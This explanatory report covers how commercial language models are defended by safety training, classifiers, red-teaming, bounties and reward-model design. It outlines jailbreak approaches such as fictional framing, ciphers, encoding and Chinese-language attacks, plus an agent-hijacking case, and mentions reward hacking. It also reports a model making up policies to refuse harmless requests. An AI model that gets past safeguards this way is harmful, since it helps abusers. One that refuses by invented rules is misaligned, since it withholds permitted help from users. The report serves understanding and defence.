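# Two-Layer Safety Defences in Commercial Language Models: Safety Training and Real-Time Filtering

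## Two places to stop a harmful answer: the model and the service around it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, programs that write text in reply to text. Some customers will want help with serious harm, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a hospital's network, and the companies try to stop them in two places. They train the model to refuse such requests, and this trained behaviour is the training-time layer. They also run separate software around the model that checks what users send and what the model returns. These checks are the inference-time layer, since "inference" is the field's word for running a trained model.

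Whether a safeguard is in the model or in the service around it largely determines who can change it, how quickly they can do so, and whether a user can remove it.

### Where refusals come from

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. A long answer takes thousands of these steps. The probability of an answer y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) at each step t.

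A model produces its answer piece by piece, so a filter can cut it off partway through. A refusal is also a likely continuation of the prompt. Training has made "I can't help with that" a likely response to certain prompts, but the model has no separate rule against weapons recipes, and rewording the prompt may make a refusal less likely.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting model has learned a good deal of chemistry and has no particular tendency to withhold it. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with model answers, some of which are refusals. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback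 (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to score answers according to those preferences. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more probable.

### Who runs the checks

A closed model is available to customers only through its provider's service. Its weights stay on computers belonging to the provider or a chosen partner. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter.

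Open and closed models both rely on safety training, but commercial closed models often add independent filtering. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on commercial models in English and Chinese, describes open models as relying on fine-tuning and RLHF, with no real-time monitoring of their output. It describes commercial closed models as often having a "dual-layer defense" of safety training plus independent filtering. Its review of earlier work describes how three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, combine extensive human feedback with feedback from AI models. Training has remained important for closed models since then. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits new training techniques with making the model much harder to talk into misbehaviour than its predecessor.

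Closed and open-weight models both get safety training, but the provider of a closed model also runs checks around it that the customer cannot switch off. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that a central service lets the developer track use and cut off users, whereas releasing the weights removes every restriction that depended on the service. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filters and fine-tune it to stop refusing.

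Huang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 through an interface and list it among their closed models, but DeepSeek published its weights. A request to a company's hosted copy of R1 passes through whatever checks that company runs, while the same weights on a private machine have no outside checks unless the owner installs some. Huang and colleagues note that people who deploy open models have to assemble the filtering themselves, and some do. Open models can therefore have a second layer, but nobody can enforce its use.

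### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer of a closed service asks how to make a nerve agent and says it is research for a novel. Providers differ in which checks they run and in what order, but published descriptions, mostly OpenAI's, suggest a route like the following.

The service looks up who is asking before it passes a request to the model. An ordinary account is enough for most purposes, but not for specialised cybersecurity models. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Cybersecurity checks* describes a reviewed programme in which each approval covers a particular person or service, project and model. Customers of the most capable of these models must also register the network addresses they will connect from. The provider controls this step entirely and can change it by editing an account record, without retraining the model.

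Next the provider can screen the request itself, with a list of forbidden terms or, more flexibly, with a classifier, a model that scores text for harm. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Context Injection*, give a compact formal version of this step. Let x be the request, M the protected model and Φ(x) a yes-or-no judgement of high risk. The service returns

- a fixed refusal, if Φ(x) = 1;
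- M(R ⊕ x), if Φ(x) = 0,

where R is a short written risk report and ⊕ means that the report goes in front of the request. An ordinary input filter is the same thing without R. Their addition is meant for cases like the novelist's question, where the framing may get the request past a simple filter but a warning could still help the model recognise what it is dealing with. The provider controls the screen and can alter it without touching M. It may still have to retrain the classifier, which is a smaller job.

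If the request gets through, the model answers or refuses. Training governs this step. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI describes training ChatGPT to refuse instructions and planning that could enable violence, while still discussing violence for historical or educational reasons and leaving out operational detail. The novelist might get a scene about a frightened chemist that leaves out the chemistry. The provider controls this behaviour too. It can change the behaviour temporarily by placing instructions in the prompt, as Xu and colleagues do with their report, but a lasting change requires further training. GPT-6 Astra relies on both the service and the model. The service flags some users as potentially high risk, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse more broadly when a user has been flagged.

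A further check can run while the model is generating its answer. The security vendor NeuralTrust, summarising OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, describes classifiers that read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. When the classifiers flag harmful content, the service pauses the text and a separate check determines whether to block it or let it resume. Again, the provider controls the classifier and can replace it without changing the model. A new model will generally need a new classifier, though, because each one is built to read a particular model's activations.

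The service's last chance to stop a harmful answer is during delivery. If it holds the answer until the model finishes, it can check the whole text before the customer sees any of it. A service that streams text as the model writes can still cut the answer off, but the customer has already read the beginning. Instead of blocking, OpenAI may also send a suspicious prompt to a less capable model or escalate the case for enforcement, according to the trade outlet SC Media. The provider sets these rules in its software and can change them without retraining the model.

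Review can continue after the answer has been sent. Automated systems look for patterns across an account, human reviewers read what those systems flag, and the provider can close the account. This step is useful because, as OpenAI points out, a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a long series. The provider can revise the rules for review at any time. Later review depends on stored data, though, and some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI does not retain theirs. For these customers, OpenAI adds checks on individual requests, presumably because there will be little to review later. These checks can interrupt a streamed answer with an error message.

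Of all these steps, only the model's own answer or refusal survives if someone copies the weights and runs them elsewhere.

### Why training was not enough

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a system's safeguards. The novelist's framing is a mild and familiar attempt at one. Jailbreaks can work even on models that have had careful safety training, and they are the main reason providers added a second layer.

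Xu and colleagues pass on a diagnosis from earlier research with two parts. Training gives a model competing objectives, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and a prompt can set them against each other. Safety training also generalises less widely than the abilities it is supposed to restrain. Pretraining covers nearly every kind of text there is, and the examples of refusals cover far fewer, so a request in an unfamiliar form may reach the knowledge without triggering the refusal. The results of Huang and colleagues fit this second part. Across the four services they tested, attacks in Chinese consistently succeeded more often than the same attacks in English, and they suggest that developers have done most of their safety work in English. (The evidence is only suggestive. They attacked services from outside, so a filter that copes badly with Chinese could produce the same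 pattern.)

A developer can respond to a new jailbreak with more training, but Xu and colleagues point out that this is expensive to repeat and may not keep up with new attacks. Each round also risks disrupting the model's other behaviour, so the developer has to test it again. Filters are easier to change. An operator can add a term to a blocklist or lower a threshold as soon as someone has checked the effect. Traditional classifiers take longer to change. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that they learn from thousands of labelled examples and usually have to be retrained when the policy changes. gpt-oss-safeguard avoids this by reading the written policy each time it judges a text, so an operator can change its behaviour by rewriting the policy. It is reasonable to expect the simpler repairs within days, but a classifier that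 needs new data may take longer.

The other argument for a second layer is that two imperfect barriers should stop more attacks than one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science that independent experts write for governments, calls this defence in depth. If one attack in ten gets past the training, one in ten gets past the filter, and the two fail independently, only one in a hundred should get past both. There is reason to doubt that they fail independently. A disguise that gets a weapons question past the model by presenting it as fiction may well get it past the filter too, particularly if the two learned from similar data. In the worst case, every attack that gets past the training also gets past the filter, and the figure stays at one in ten. How much a filter adds therefore depends on how much its failures overlap with the model's, which has to be measured.

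### Counting failures

The usual measure of a defence's weakness is its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful content sought. A model that picks tokens by probability may refuse a question once and answer it the next time, so Huang and colleagues asked each of 32 forbidden questions 25 times. For the same reason, an attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts allowed. The *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would produce that result, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is roughly 0.5. Reporting either figure alone would give the wrong impression of the defence.

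Whether the attackers targeted the model alone or the whole service matters just as much. In the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document released with the model, OpenAI warns that some of its test results cover only the model. It expects fewer bad answers in the live service, which has other safeguards. That expectation is reasonable, but results for the model alone can't confirm it.

A universal jailbreak is one that can be reused on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". Researchers worry about these more than about jailbreaks that work on a single request, because someone trying to build a weapon needs answers to many questions, and finding a new jailbreak for each one would take much longer.

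Filters also produce false positives, which are harmless exchanges that a classifier wrongly marks as harmful. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier marks, rightly or wrongly. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest, or about 1,000. The flag rate is only about 0.11%, but about eleven of every twelve flags are mistakes. This happens because harmful exchanges are rare, not because the classifier is faulty, and any filter that looks for rare things in a large amount of traffic will have the same problem.

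### More than two layers

"Two layers" is a simplification, because providers now use more kinds of safeguard. The contents list of the GPT-5.5 system card has four headings for cybersecurity safeguards alone: the model's safety training, a conversation monitor, enforcement against accounts, and trust-based access. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, also distinguishes safeguards that control who may use a model from those that detect what users do with it.

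In *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues sort current practice into five safeguards on three levels.

| Level | Safeguard | Place in the two-layer picture |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Filtering of pretraining data | Earlier than the training-time layer |
| Model | Post-training techniques | The training-time layer |
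| Deployment | Monitoring | The inference-time layer |
| Deployment | Access control | Around the inference-time layer |
| Governance | Evaluations before release | Outside both |

Filtering the pretraining data means removing hazardous material before the model learns from it. A jailbreak can get past a refusal, but it can't extract material the model never learned. In GovAI's scheme, evaluations before release inform the conditions of release and the design of the other safeguards, and continue to do so afterwards. They don't block individual requests. OpenAI has since described a similar arrangement. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company said in November 2026 that a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. It had already delayed some models,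 GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because they were not yet up to its safety standards.

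## Red-teaming as a source of training data and tests

Nobody can tell from a model's weights which prompts will get past its training, so providers attack their own systems or pay others to do it. This is called red-teaming. Providers use the successful attacks to train the model and its filters and to test later versions.

### Who does the attacking

In-house testers have the most information. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), much of the internal testing used the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and the private policies behind the safeguards. Testers who can see why an attack failed can adjust it, which makes them well suited to probing known weak points. Part of their work was to rerun old jailbreaks and try systematic variations on them.

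A bounty programme pays members of the public for attacks that work. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes one that tests the filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Payments ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, depending on how many questions the jailbreak worked on and how good the answers were. If a skilled attacker needs about 50 hours to find a good universal jailbreak, the top payment is $520 an hour. The rate matters because the finder could sell the jailbreak to someone else. Anthropic hires threat-intelligence firms to watch black markets, and acknowledges that higher prices there could undermine the programme.

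Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits bounties with bringing in a large number of diverse reports from a wide pool of people, and specialist teams with finding the subtler attacks that take deep technical knowledge.

Automated red-teaming uses one model to attack another, check the result and try again. OpenAI built a model called GPT-Red for this. As Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against attacks*, the company used it to train GPT-5.6 against prompt injection, in which planted instructions cause a model to do something its designers did not intend. Automation is fast, and by late 2026 it was also producing better attacks than people in at least one area. In an October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic compared its automated system with that year's bounties on its biological-weapons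 filters. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. This result weakens the case for relying on bounties to find the strongest attacks, though people may still be better at finding kinds of weakness that nobody has thought to search for automatically.

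Outside testers include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They are particularly good at finding faults in the parts of a service that surround the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example from ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two software vulnerabilities and at first thought them useless to an attacker, but then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI found configuration faults that let harmful material enter or leave the service without triggering moderation. Testers who only look for cleverer prompts could easily miss such faults.

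Private organisations do similar work. SecureBio tests biological safeguards, and the research nonprofit FAR.AI can compare one provider's defences with another's.

### Grading what an attack obtained

A jailbroken model may agree to help and then give a useless answer, so testers need to measure how much an attack obtained. A common method is rubric grading. Suppose the forbidden question were "How do I bake a sourdough loaf at home?" The developer collects answers from a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse and has no filters around it, and lists the details that keep turning up:

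1. Feed the starter until it doubles in size.
2. Use about 70 g of water per 100 g of flour.
3. Add salt at about 2% of the flour's weight.
4. Rest the flour and water before adding the salt.
5. Fold the dough every half hour.
6. Let it rise for four to five hours in a warm room.
7. Shape it tightly.
8. Leave it in the fridge overnight.
9. Bake it in a covered pot at 250 °C.
10. Take the lid off after 20 minutes.

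If the helpful-only model's answers contain eight of these on average and the threshold is half that score, an attack succeeds when its answer contains at least four. A jailbreak that obtains a page of baking advice with only three of them fails, even though the model never refused.

Anthropic used this half-score threshold when it compared versions of its biology filters. In an earlier public challenge about chemical weapons, it had set a separate pass mark for each question, and the marks varied a good deal in difficulty. An attacker needed 4 points on each of two questions, but the helpful-only model averaged 4.4 on one and 9.6 on the other. A "successful" answer could match nearly all of the unguarded model's detail or less than half of it.

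Counting elements has other weaknesses. The sourdough rubric gives the same credit for the starter as for taking off the lid, even though a loaf won't rise without a starter. A rubric built from a model's own answers may also include that model's mistakes. Low scores are also hard to interpret. Anthropic found that jailbroken answers usually scored below helpful-only ones, and took this as a sign that jailbreaks damage the answers. But it acknowledged that attackers moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, which probably explains much of the gap. On one of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored higher, at 4.8 against 4.4.

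Models do much of this grading. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes using the company's own models to grade safety tests, with human review as a further check. When a task has a checkable result, a tester can skip the rubric and see whether the jailbroken model still completes the task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a test on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the best universal jailbreak from the automated search and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% at first and none after OpenAI added further protections.

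### One finding, start to finish

Suppose a bug bounty participant reports a way to disguise a weapons question so that the model answers it in detail and the filter doesn't block the answer. Published accounts each cover part of what happens next, and together they suggest the following steps.

Staff reproduce the attack and grade the answer. How urgently they respond depends on the grade, how many other questions the disguise works for, and whether it is already public. Anthropic also weighs what resources a fix would need and how the fix would affect legitimate users.

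A single prompt makes poor training data, because a classifier could learn to recognise only its wording. A language model therefore writes variants of the attack. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, which it split into an earlier and a later half. After training on variants of the earlier attacks, the classifier let through 0.53% of the later ones, down from 11%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, although putting it into service could take days. But false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks it can probably reduce them by adding more harmless biology to the training data.

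The same attacks can help train the model. Developers can pair the prompts with refusals for fine-tuning, or correct a reward model that scored the harmful answer too highly. Anthropic says that when its evaluation or detection systems flag harmful output, its Safeguards team can work with the fine-tuning teams to update the reward models. For a quicker fix, they can adjust the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives.

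Using the same attack to repair both layers may make their failures overlap more. For biological misuse, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. Separate training should help, but presumably only to the extent that the training examples also differ.

Staff also need to know which layer failed, which a test of the whole service may not reveal. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening when the biological classifiers were switched off. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused them, so an ordinary test of the service would have missed the problem. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated configurations on November 6. An updated variant refused every request even without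 the classifiers, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

Finally, the provider adds the attack to a regression test, a fixed set of attacks that it reruns on later versions to check that old vulnerabilities stay fixed. Anthropic built one from bounty attacks that obtained at least half the detail of a helpful-only answer. Its previous system scored 93.1% on the set, and the version it was about to release scored 98.3%.

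A provider that trains and tests on the same attack learns only whether the training worked against that attack. For its fixed jailbreak tests of Astra, OpenAI therefore took half the prompts from an attacker model not used to produce training data. Anthropic's split by date is a weaker check, because later attacks in a campaign probably resemble earlier ones. Comparisons between models also need care. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. According to the system card, the prompts in its fixed tests were designed to beat earlier models, and comparing models on such prompts favours the newer one.

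More training data can't fix every weakness that red-teaming finds. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports during its 2025 testing, and some led to changes in the product's engineering or in how OpenAI enforced its policies. Government testers also found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges by encoding them, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. Anthropic's ASL-3 report gives a timeline of one to ten days for many classifier adjustments and weeks to months for a redesign.

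### When testers find nothing

A run of failed attacks can put an upper bound on the success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 300 failed attempts a tester could say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. But that bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool. Real attackers choose their own methods, and a new one may work nearly every time.

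OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Four private organisations also tested the safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. Yet UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific attacks, but UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

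According to SC Media, GPT-5 went through about 5,000 hours of red-teaming before its release in August 2025, and at least three groups of researchers then claimed to have jailbroken it. The Decoder reported that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours and could not verify how well OpenAI's final fix worked.

GPU-hours are a poor measure of red-teaming effort. OpenAI reports 200,000 GPU-hours for Astra, less than a third of the GPT-5.6 total, but this figure covers only one measured portion of the work and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its newer attacking models get more out of each hour.

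Access makes an even bigger difference. Government testers of both companies' systems could see the classifiers' outputs while they worked, and OpenAI switched off account bans for UK AISI in 2025. OpenAI reasonably responds to the resulting jailbreaks by arguing that real attackers would not have these advantages. By the end of that collaboration, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned. So a jailbreak found with inside access does not show that an outsider could find it as easily. Failing to find one despite that access is stronger evidence that the defences work than failing without it.

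The provider usually sets the rules too. In the Astra tests, four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Those criteria required an attack to obtain more of the content OpenAI's policies forbid, and graded it by how much of the model's ability it preserved. This result does not rule out weaker jailbreaks. Even government testers may depend on the provider's definitions. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that OpenAI supplied the malicious requests on which UK AISI tested its jailbreak. The testers succeeded, but if they had failed, the result would have covered only the requests that OpenAI had included.

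Companies and attackers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed one shortly after the launch of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which does not rule out milder ones. A shared severity scale would make such statements easier to compare, and OpenAI says it is working on one with industry partners.

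Some failures come from how filters are configured rather than from clever prompts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that disabled both blocking and logging for contractors' conversations. The filters could have passed every attack test and still given no protection in those conversations. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors involved.

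Neither company claims that red-teaming can prove a system secure. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic estimated that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly known and available on at most 10–20% of days. It considered this acceptable partly because it expected someone building a CBRN weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and because jailbreaks tend to make the answers worse. It was less confident about protection against someone who needed only a little help.

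## Refusal training and safety reward models

Fine-tuning on successful attacks paired with refusals only teaches the model to imitate answers someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward model scores them, so the trained model's eventual behaviour depends heavily on which answers score well. Scoring is difficult when the most helpful answer is also the most dangerous, and developers have scored such cases in quite different ways.

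### From a preference to a score

When a person has chosen between two answers to a prompt, the reward model gives each answer a number, r, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This is the form in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open-weight models of that name. The σ term is the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice the person actually made. The loss is small when the reward model confidently agrees with the person and large when it confidently disagrees.

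In the example of the novelist who asked how to make a nerve agent, the annotator prefers a tense laboratory scene with no usable chemistry to an answer with working instructions. If the reward model initially scores the scene 0.1 and the instructions 0.9, the difference is −0.8, σ(−0.8) is about 0.31, and the loss is about 1.17. After some training, the scores might be 1.4 and −0.6. The difference is then 2, σ(2) is about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. The size of the gradient on each score is proportional to 1 − σ, which has fallen from 0.69 to 0.12, so training adjusts the scores most for pairs that the reward model still ranks wrongly.

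Meta's annotators also recorded how much better the chosen answer was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Meta subtracted a margin from the difference in scores, using larger margins for clearer preferences. With a margin of 1, the difference of 2 in the example would give a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.13, and training would keep widening the difference.

During reinforcement learning, Meta subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty is β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. Without it, a model can drift towards odd answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike, a failure called reward hacking.

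Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses the same kind of loss but replaces r with β log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer and π₀ is the probability that a fixed reference copy assigns to it. Training on the novelist's pair would make the scene more likely and the instructions less likely than they are under the copy.

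### Two scores and a switch

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, with separate guidelines for annotators, because it expected a single model to have difficulty learning both. A single model would have to score detailed instructions highly for baking bread but poorly for making nerve agents. Meta's own data contained about 1.4 million comparisons.

The two scores still had to become one reward. Meta's rule was a switch:

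- use the safety score if the prompt carries a tag marking it as likely to draw out unsafe answers, or if the safety score is below 0.15;
- otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

If an answer to an untagged prompt had a safety score of 0.14, it therefore received a very low reward. At 0.16, the safety score was ignored, and the same answer could receive the full reward for helpfulness. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The other 45% would have been scored only on helpfulness unless their prompts were tagged.

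The safety reward model agreed with annotators on 64.5% of the safety test pairs. GPT-4, which Meta prompted to choose the better answer, agreed on 58.1%, and guessing would get 50%. Many of the pairs were close, which helps explain the low figures. Where annotators had called one answer significantly better, the safety model agreed 94.3% of the time. Its training data may also have limited it. In 35% of the safety comparisons both answers were unsafe, so the annotator could only pick the less bad one. The reward model could learn from these pairs which answer was worse, but not how bad an answer must be to count as unsafe.

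Meta reported that the latest version of its chat model beat ChatGPT in more than 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. The result was more favourable when Meta's own reward models were the judge, as expected, because the chat model was trained to score well on them.

### Written rules in place of raters

Human comparisons are expensive, and the model picks up the annotators' habits. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had already described how Anthropic could train a model without human labels of harm. They wrote 16 short principles and had a model apply them in two stages.

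The first stage produces fine-tuning data. A helpful-only model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its own answer under a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. After four rounds, the developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The second stage produces preference data. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt, and another model judges which answer better satisfies a principle. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 70%, the training target is 70%, so a doubtful judgement counts for less than a confident one. Bai and colleagues mixed 182,831 of these AI-made harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and trained one reward model on both. This in effect combined safety and helpfulness in the data, with no explicit formula for trading one off against the other.

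Crowdworkers rated the resulting models significantly more harmless than models trained on human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favoured the new models, because Bai and colleagues told the raters to prefer an explained objection over an evasive answer when both were equally harmless, while the human-feedback models had learned from older data that probably rewarded evasion. When trained too much, the new models scolded users or added stock reassurance, such as telling someone who had asked a racist question that they were valued.

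A principle like "choose the less harmful response" leaves the definition of harm to the judging model. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted OpenAI's instructions to be as specific as those it would give a human annotator. To show why, they describe how some annotators ranking answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help someone in another country.

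Their method breaks a policy into propositions that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's values". A grading model estimates the probability φ that each one is true. The total reward is

R(total) = R(ordinary) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ,

where R(ordinary) comes from a reward model trained only for helpfulness. Suppose that a refusal has an ordinary reward of 0.5, that the proposition "refuses" has a weight of 2 for this kind of request, and that "judgemental" has a weight of −1.5. If the grader gives these propositions probabilities of 0.98 and 0.9, the total is 0.5 + 1.96 − 1.35 = 1.11. Take out the lecture, so that the second probability drops to 0.05, and the total rises to about 2.39.

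Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on synthetic answers whose correct ranking followed from the policy. Fitting penalised any pair in which the better answer did not score at least 1 point higher than the worse one. It took a couple of minutes on a laptop because there were only about 20 features for each type of response. The method needed 518 human-labelled answers, but it also needed a capable grading model. The largest grading model judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%.

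The main experiment compared three models in a blind human evaluation.

| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless prompts answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. Rule-based rewards scored highest, but the model with no safety data also beat the one that never gave an unsafe answer, so the measure needs caution. F1 gives about the same weight to a needless refusal as to an unsafe answer, which might be fair for requests about rude jokes but hardly for requests about nerve agents. Human raters judged that only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a firm refusal. On a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts from public chat logs, an automated grader rated the model without safety data safe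 69% of the time, compared with 96% for rule-based rewards and 99.8% for human labels.

### Teaching the model the policy

In all these methods, the written policy shapes the labels or scores, and the model learns the rules indirectly, through rewards. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that trains a reasoning model on the policy text itself. OpenAI used the method for its o-series models, which write a chain of thought before they answer.

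Developers first train a model to be helpful, without safety data. They then add the relevant part of the policy to each safety-related prompt and have the model reason and answer. A second model, which is also given the policy, grades the results, and the developers discard the poor ones. They delete the policy text from the remaining prompts and fine-tune the model on the prompts, reasoning and answers. The reasoning still cites the policy, so the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. The developers then apply reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is also given the policy.

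In OpenAI's example, a user disguises a request with a simple cipher. The model decodes it in its chain of thought, identifies it as a request for help evading the police, applies the policy that forbids this, and refuses. A model that had learned only which wordings lead to refusals might well have failed to recognise the request.

OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1 compares the model with GPT-4o, which does not reason before it answers. On a set of difficult harmful requests, 92% of o1's answers were safe, compared with 71.3% of GPT-4o's. o1 also answered slightly more of the questions in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (94%, up from 92.4%). The increase was much larger for harmless prompts that combined text with an image, from 48% to 96%, though the share of safe answers to harmful prompts of this kind fell from 99% to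 96%. The two models differ in much more than safety training, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the method.

A model that recalls rules from memory can recall rules that do not exist. OpenAI ran a monitor over about 102,000 chains of thought and found 91, fewer than one in a thousand, in which the model had made up a policy and withheld something because of it. In one, a user asked for help with a study plan for a Chinese university, and the model refused because it reasoned that this was a kind of academic "doping".

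### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

Deliberative alignment, as OpenAI first used it, still trained the model to decide whether to comply or refuse. That decision depends on what the user seems to want, which is often unclear. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with two prompts that ask o3 for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. o3 fully answered the prompt that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which is blunter. Since both prompts sought the same details, o3 either gave out dangerous information or refused a harmless request.

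As an alternative, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe completions, answers that help as far as they safely can. Fine-tuning teaches the model three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. In reinforcement learning, the reward is h × s, where h measures helpfulness and s measures compliance with the policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A refusal can get a fairly high h if it explains itself and suggests a useful alternative.

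To see what multiplying achieves, consider three possible answers to the novelist, with invented scores:

| Answer | h | s | h + s | 2h + s | h × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene without the chemistry | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the sum ranks the answers in the same order as the product, with the same gaps between them. But if helpfulness counts double, the sum gives the working instructions the highest reward. Doubling h in the product doubles every reward, so the instructions still get a reward of zero. Rule-based rewards use a sum, so they rely on the fitted weights to outweigh whatever the ordinary reward model gives a harmful answer, including answers unlike any in the fitting data.

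A weakness of the product is that it may reward a partial violation more than a bare refusal when the model can't find a useful safe answer. For example, an answer containing much of the chemistry might score h = 0.9 and s = 0.3, for a reward of 0.27, which is less than the scene earns but more than the bare refusal does. This might help explain why safe-completion training made the model slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour in the controlled experiment. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe.

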